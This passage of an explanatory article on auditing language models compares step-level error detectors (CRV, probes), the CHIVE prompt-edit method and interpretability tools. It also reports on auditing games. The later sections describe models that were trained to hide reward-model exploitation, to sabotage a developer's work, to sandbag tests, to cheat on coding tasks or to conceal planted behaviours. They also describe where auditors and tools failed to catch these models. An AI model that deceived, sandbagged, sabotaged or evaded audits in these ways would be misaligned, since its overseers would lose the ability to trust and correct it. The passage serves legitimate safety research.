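Finally, a classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled steps which combinations of these numbers are associated with errors. It then gives each new step a suspicion score. The classifier does not use the meanings of the features, so its score cannot show that a step multiplies where it should add.

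The layout of the connections mattered less than how active and influential the features were. When set to catch 95% of wrong steps in arithmetic, CRV also flagged 37% of correct ones. That share rose to 49% without the measures of activity and influence, but only to 39% without the measures of the graph's layout.

Zhao and colleagues build the graph at the last token of a step, when any wrong number is already in the text, so the classifier may be detecting the model's response to a mistake as well as the computation that produced it. When they built the graph just before the step instead, the AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and stayed at 0.70 on word problems. Some of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, but this early signal may only indicate that the next step is hard.

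### The reading that remains

The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K word problems. The table combines their results with the share of wrong steps in each dataset to show what an auditor would face in 1,000 steps.

| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best other method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
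| AUROC of CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Correct steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| Wrong steps per 1,000 | 2 | 12 | 66 |
| Wrong steps caught | 1.9 | 11.4 | 62.7 |
| Correct steps flagged | 790 | 366 | 744 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.2% | 3% | 8% |

On word problems, the auditor using CRV would read 806 steps to find about 63 errors. The auditor would find as many on average by reading 950 steps chosen at random, so CRV saves only 144 steps, compared with 572 on arithmetic.

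An auditor without enough time to catch 95% of errors could read only the highest-scoring steps. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) is roughly the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, averaged over all levels of recall. For CRV it is 29% on arithmetic and 14% on word problems, compared with 1.2% and 6.6% for steps picked at random. Ranking therefore helps a lot on arithmetic but much less on word problems.

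The Boolean result is the least certain because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps. The AUROC could easily be off by 0.08, though CRV would still be ahead. Arithmetic and Boolean logic don't require CRV, since an ordinary program can check such steps exactly, but they are useful for testing the idea because the right answers are known.

### A separate classifier for each task

CRV mostly failed when the researchers trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

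| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on Boolean logic scored below 0.5 on word problems, so it tended to give correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. A classifier trained on all three tasks together did almost as well on each task as one trained on that task alone, except on Boolean logic. But this only shows that one classifier can learn several tasks from labelled examples of each.

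To use CRV on loan decisions, a bank would have to train it on labelled steps from its own loan chains, because training on school problems would not carry over. Those steps would have to include enough wrong ones to learn from. The word-problem dataset has about 577 wrong steps among 8,737. If only 1.2% of the steps in loan chains were wrong, as in the arithmetic dataset, the bank would have to label about 48,000 steps to find 577 wrong ones. If it switched models, it would need new transcoders and new labelled chains, because the graphs describe one particular model's computation.

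### Who decides which steps are wrong

The researchers labelled each arithmetic and Boolean logic step in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the step was correct, and a program checked whether the expression still had the right value after the step. For example, if the task is (3 + 5) × 2 and the first step gives 8, the remaining expression should be 8 × 2, which also equals 16. The researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous steps, so the scores are probably better than they would be on an unfiltered set.

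A program cannot check the prose of the word problems, so only the larger model labeled them, and people reviewed some of its labels by hand. In a separate check on about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, the human annotators agreed with each other on 87.3% of steps (kappa 0.42) and with the model on 84.1% (kappa 0.26). Most disagreements were about steps after a first error. The final datasets leave those steps out, so the remaining labels are probably better than these figures suggest, but the results do not cover what happens after a mistake.

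Even a few bad labels matter when wrong steps are rare. Suppose the larger model caught every wrong step in the word problems but also marked 3% of the correct steps as wrong. Of every 1,000 steps, it would label 66 as wrong, but about 29 of those would be correct, and the classifier would learn to repeat those mistakes.

Other internal methods also depend on labels. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes a detector that uses the model's internal states to look for the first wrong step. One version needs labels even when in use, so it only shows how much information those states contain. A second version learns to imitate the first and can then work without labels.

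### Simpler detectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states (the numbers one layer passes to the next) as input, without replacing any part of the network. The two probes in Zhao and colleagues' comparison did little better than chance, scoring 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on word problems. But these probes were weak, because they averaged the hidden states over the whole step. On two of the three tasks, they worked best at the layer where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed it, and an average at that layer contains little more than which words the step uses.

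*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced a better probe, which reads the hidden states of all layers at every token of a step and has fewer than 10 million parameters. On GSM8K word problems, its AUPR for steps by Qwen3-8B was 0.65 to 0.67, depending on which model had labelled the training data. The best text-reading process reward model reached 0.70, and guessing would give about 0.06. CRV's AUPR was 0.14 on the same kind of problem, with a similar share of wrong steps. The two studies used different models and labels, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap casts doubt on the idea that attribution graphs contain much more information about errors than hidden states do.

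Ni and colleagues also found that combining a probe's score with a process reward model's score worked better than either alone. The probe and the reward model therefore catch partly different errors, so an auditor who already has a text-based verifier may still benefit from adding a probe.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with a strong language model reading the text. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) later made such a comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, using Meta's own transcoders. The task was to recognise unfaithful chains, which CRV was not designed for. On algebra problems, a language model that read the chain was right 73.7% of the time and CRV 63.0%. On questions about common misconceptions, CRV did better, at 68.0% against 61.1%. On the other two datasets, CRV ran out of memory on a graphics processor with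 80 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues' own method traces only a few informative tokens in each sentence, which cut peak memory use by about half. It outperformed both CRV and the language model on all the datasets where they could be compared.

### Correcting an answer by changing one feature

Unlike probes, attribution graphs let a researcher look for the feature behind an error and change it. In one case, Llama had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 when it should have added 7 first, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph led the researchers to a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplying. They set this feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake. It then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147.

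In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It calculated 41 inside the brackets, then subtracted that result from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These cases show that the features affected the steps, but not how often such a repair works, because Zhao and colleagues report only two successes and no failure rate. The researchers also knew which operation the model should have used. An auditor who did not know this could not tell whether to suppress multiplication or strengthen it.

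Attempts to use a general error signal have gone badly. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a whole chain would end in a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-3B it reached an AUROC of 0.95, but none of the four ways they tried to correct answers with it worked well:

- Removing the error signal from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.
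- Choosing the least suspicious of 12 chains gave 62% accuracy, against 75% for a majority vote.
- Having the model try again lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Blending in hidden states from a correct chain in equal parts reduced accuracy from 65% to zero.

The two studies are compatible. A probe's score can indicate that a chain will probably fail without indicating the right next step, whereas the multiplication feature corresponds to a specific operation. The probe may also be detecting hard problems. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong chains on the same problem. The wrong chains had higher error scores in several ordinary models, but not in the one reasoning model they tested, for which they had only 14 problems.

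### Longer chains and other models

Zhao and colleagues chose a model that does not reason at length because searching and backtracking would have made single steps harder to study. They describe CRV as a research tool and say it needs orders of magnitude more computation than simpler methods. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building one graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At one minute per step, a chain of 100 steps would take an hour and 40 minutes, not counting training the transcoders.

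The graphs are also approximate. A transcoder does not reproduce an MLP's output exactly, so the graph includes "error" nodes for what the features leave unexplained. The method takes the attention patterns as given. If a model read the wrong number from a loan file because it attended to the wrong line, the graph could show that the number influenced the answer, but not why the model attended to that line.

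*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to code, treating each line as a step. It used Gemma-2-2B, an even smaller model, and labels from GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. When the method caught 95% of the wrong lines, it also flagged 78% to 81% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on one language scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on another. These results are close to those for word problems, but they don't independently confirm them, since Zheng Zhao worked on both projects.

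Long reasoning chains are harder to check because a model may notice a wrong step and correct it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) therefore looked for the step after which a chain rarely recovered. They resampled from many points in chains by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and marked the step after which the chance of a right answer stayed at or below about 10%. They then tested whether probes could find that step without resampling.

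No single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step using only the length of the chain. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task failed to beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it, but in only one of two training set-ups.

Probes were better at predicting whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. But a classifier using only eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the chain backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe was also least reliable on chains that a single step had ruined, where an auditor would most want help. On the larger model, it rated 81% of these chains as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of wrong chains that could still have been saved at every point tested.

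Transcoder features did help with the narrower task of determining whether the model had been unable to solve a problem from the start or had gone wrong partway. They raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over the best method that did not use the model's internals. A developer could use this to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, but the method works only on a finished chain whose answer is already known to be wrong, and it does not identify the step that caused the wrong answer.

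## Transcript reading compared with tools that read a model's internals

Detectors such as CRV score each step for suspicion but do not explain why the model behaved as it did. Other tools describe parts of a model's internal computation in words, which could help an auditor find the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compared three such tools with reading the conversation alone and found no benefit from any of them. But similar tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so their value seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for.

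### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

An explanation of a model's behaviour implies a prediction. If a model refused a loan because it treated the overtime as irregular, adding payslips that show the same overtime every month should make refusals rarer. An auditor can run the model many times on both versions of the file and compare the refusal rates. This test changes the file instead of resampling within the model's reasoning chain, so the auditor does not need the raw chain.

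Karvonen and colleagues automated such tests in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which they released in August 2026. It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer.
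3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, rounds the result down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. Among other edits, CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and with that change only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

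| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Parameter names that suggest limits caused most of the errors, and the rest of the script made no clear difference. A person marking Gemma's answer could have seen that the range was wrong, but could only have guessed that the names were the cause.

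An edit can mislead if it changes more than one thing. In the Gemma data, about an eighth of the edits gave a different result when an agent repeated them. The researchers removed about a tenth of the rest because those edits changed several things at once. CHIVE also covers only frequent behaviours, so it would miss an error that a model rarely makes.

### Predicting what an edit will do

To compare the internal tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims. One claim, for example, was that renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma gave the wrong range. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

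A predictor model then read the transcript (the prompt and the reply) and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute at each token:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with a short description in words.
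- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.

The table shows the AUROC for three predictor models on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
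| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers got the same result on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more or fewer tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool, without success. The transcript-only scores of about 0.8 left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

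### What the descriptions left out

The tools' output usually described both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). That figure covers the tokens the predictor chose to examine, but searching every token raised it only to 1.2%.

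Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the transcript. Adding them to its estimates raised the AUROC by 0.001.

Sometimes a description did reveal something new. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The predictor had attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation but never the surrounding code, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same explanation for the expression alone.

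In another case, the descriptions led the predictor to the wrong answer. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one, so it used "xqc", which it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had found that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

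With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for an overall drop of about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that Qwen3-8B used private information about itself when predicting its own behaviour. They trained Qwen to predict how edits would change its behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. The Llama model did just as well, and a similar test with the roles reversed gave the same result.

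### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who do not know what the behaviour is try to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the model learned about 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then learned to hide its objective when questioned.

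Four teams of researchers investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed.

This is weak evidence for internal tools, because the successful teams also had training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes much of their success to that data. Luck could also explain the result, since there were only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

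Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Tools that read the model's internals and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on many more models. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. It then made ten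 guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Each came with "scaffolding", in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the technique and returned all the answers at once.

| Technique | What it does | Success with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
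| Text completion | Has the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |

Without scaffolding, the same techniques did no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal computation, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. With the same training against confessing, the tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by almost four percentage points for both kinds of model.

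In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped.

These rates overstate how useful each tool is, because an auditor who receives ten guesses, usually at least nine of them wrong, still has to work out which one is right.

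### Why internal tools helped in some tests

Planted behaviours can leave traces that are easy to recognise. If researchers train a model to know a secret word but never say it, an auditor can check which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and look for any that appear nowhere in the conversation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its tool beat the other internal tools tested on models trained to keep secrets. But in CHIVE's cases, the cause was already in the prompt, so concepts such as "maximum" and "range" would not stand out while Gemma was reading a function with those parameter names.

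The investigators also had different tasks, and a tool can be good at suggesting ideas but bad at confirming them. In *AuditBench*, the agent had to guess what the behaviour was, and a feature related to AI regulation gave it a subject to ask about. CHIVE's predictor already knew the behaviour and the proposed cause, and only had to judge whether they were connected.

The *AuditBench* agent could also follow up a lead by questioning the model, and some of its white-box tools changed the model's activations, whereas CHIVE's predictor could only read. If the predictor had been allowed to edit the prompt, it could have run the experiment instead of predicting the result, and changing activations would have been close to running it. The comparison therefore does not cover interventions such as the feature changes that Zhao and colleagues made with attribution graphs. It also did not include tools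 that trace connections between features.

Most of this evidence comes from AI investigators, which may not use tools as people do. In *AuditBench*, a sparse autoencoder applied to a model that cheated on coding tests showed features related to the format of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A programmer might have made the connection, but nobody tested this. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes lose track of long investigations in ways a person would not.

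People can also notice evidence that automated summaries leave out. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the researcher had experience with this kind of review.

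An automated auditor's results can also change with its instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors tried to get coding agents to cheat on impossible tasks. For one pair of auditor and agent, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 when the auditor could use a real software project as a model for its scenarios. For another pair, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had transcripts from a related test. Much of this kind of increase also appeared when auditors saw only a summary of the test. A tool that fails in one set-up might therefore work in another, although CHIVE's result held for three predictor models.

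### When the text omits the cause

A transcript can be misleading even when it includes a reasoning chain. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its chain. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. Editing the prompt was enough to discover the effect of the show's position. The internal tools also did not improve predictions on transcripts with reasoning chains.

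The case for internal tools is stronger when no simple edit to the prompt can test the explanation. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never wrote that down. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt could also change the task, so a difference in behaviour would be hard to interpret. Anthropic has used internal tools for this question in its assessments of new models. In CHIVE's results, these tools did not help where researchers could check the answer. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the tools fail to detect unspoken suspicions.

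Internal tools can also provide evidence for an explanation that an auditor already has in mind. In a case from earlier research that Karvonen and colleagues discuss, a model answered a calculation correctly and ignored a calculator's wrong result without saying so. A natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named this cause as their first guess every time. The explanation could therefore be guessed without the autoencoder, but the autoencoder's output was evidence for it.

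Reading text can also fail against a model trained to hide something. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Anthropic's 2025 model on Llama. Simple black-box methods did not reveal its objective, but one sparse-autoencoder feature activated when the model exploited a supposed flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places. The researchers already knew the objective when they found this feature, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know it.

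In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had investigators look for models trained to hide their abilities in tests. Reading transcripts made harmless models look suspicious. Probes of the models' activations were more useful, but they also raised false alarms. The investigators classified only one of five models correctly, and two after they were also allowed to train the models.

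### What each method costs

A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge models, or about $0.90 with fewer experiments. The table compares this with the cost of two of the human games, using the earlier hypothetical rate of $50 an hour.

| Method | Work | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIVE | 10 to 15 prompt edits, with 30 answers each | $1.90 | A tested explanation of one behaviour |
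| One person reading selected transcripts | 2 hours | $100 | All five models classified correctly |
| A team looking for hidden abilities | 240 hours | $12,000 | Two of five models classified correctly |

The figures exclude the cost of running the models under study, and the $100 also excludes the cost of the automated auditor that produced the transcripts. The methods differ in purpose too, since CHIVE is meant to explain behaviour that appears in ordinary answers, while the team was looking for something the models had been trained to hide.

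Internal tools also require access to the model's activations and an autoencoder or oracle trained for that model. Their raw output needs work before it is useful. *AuditBench* had to filter the output of its sparse autoencoder and activation oracle in several stages because it was too long and noisy for the agent.

Human games are also hard to repeat. Once investigators learn what the hidden behaviour was, they cannot search for it again with a different tool. A new team may differ in skill, and a new model may be easier or harder to audit. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. If a tool raised a team's chance of success from 35.5% to 58%, as scaffolded text completion did for the *AuditBench* agent, researchers would need about 76 teams with the tool and 76 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An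 AI agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, so *AuditBench* could test every tool in 896 runs.
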